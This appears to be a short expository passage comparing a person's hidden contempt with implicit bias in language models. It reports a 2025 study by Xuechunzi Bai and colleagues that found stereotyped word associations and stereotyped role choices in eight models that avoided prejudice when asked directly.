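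M would pass a test of conduct too, even when she felt most contemptuous of D. Nobody would know her private opinion of D unless she confessed it. Researchers have more ways to look for a hidden attitude in a language model. In 2025 Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues tested eight models that generally avoided prejudice when asked about it directly. They gave the models lists of words to pair with different social groups, a method adapted from psychological tests of implicit bias. The pairings followed many common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. When the researchers asked the models to choose between people for particular roles, the choices often followed the same stereotypes. A model might suggest a candidate with a European name for a supervisor's job and one with an African name for clerical work.

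These models had learned to answer direct questions about prejudice correctly, but they kept the word associations behind the prejudice, and these affected their choices when the question was less direct. Word associations are not opinions, so this doesn't show that the models despised anyone.
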